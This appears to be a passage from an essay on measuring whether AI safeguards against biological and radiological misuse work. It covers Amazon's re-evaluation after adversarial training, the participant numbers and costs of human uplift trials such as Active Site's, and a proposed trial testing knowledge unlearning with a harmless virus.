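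Amazon came closest to this design. After confirming uplift in the radiological field, it added adversarial examples to the model's training and updated its content moderation. When it repeated the evaluation, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A developer can therefore check a safeguard by measuring its effect on people instead of on a test score. But Amazon did not remove the knowledge, so unlearning or filtering can't explain the result.

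The number of participants needed is a serious obstacle. If 6% of people complete a set of laboratory tasks in one group and 12% in another, a trial needs about 350 people per group, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would need more than 1,000 people, nearly seven times as many as Active Site recruited. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, although METR says that most of the costs were fixed and that skilled staff are harder to find than money. Measuring progress through the intermediate steps would require fewer participants than counting only those who finish.

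Researchers could run the trial with the harmless virus that Active Site used. They would remove a model's knowledge of that virus and compare how far novices got with the reduced model and with the original. Both models should have web search, because many real users could also search the web. If novices did equally well with both, removing the knowledge would have little value against anyone with an internet connection, however far the model's test score had fallen.
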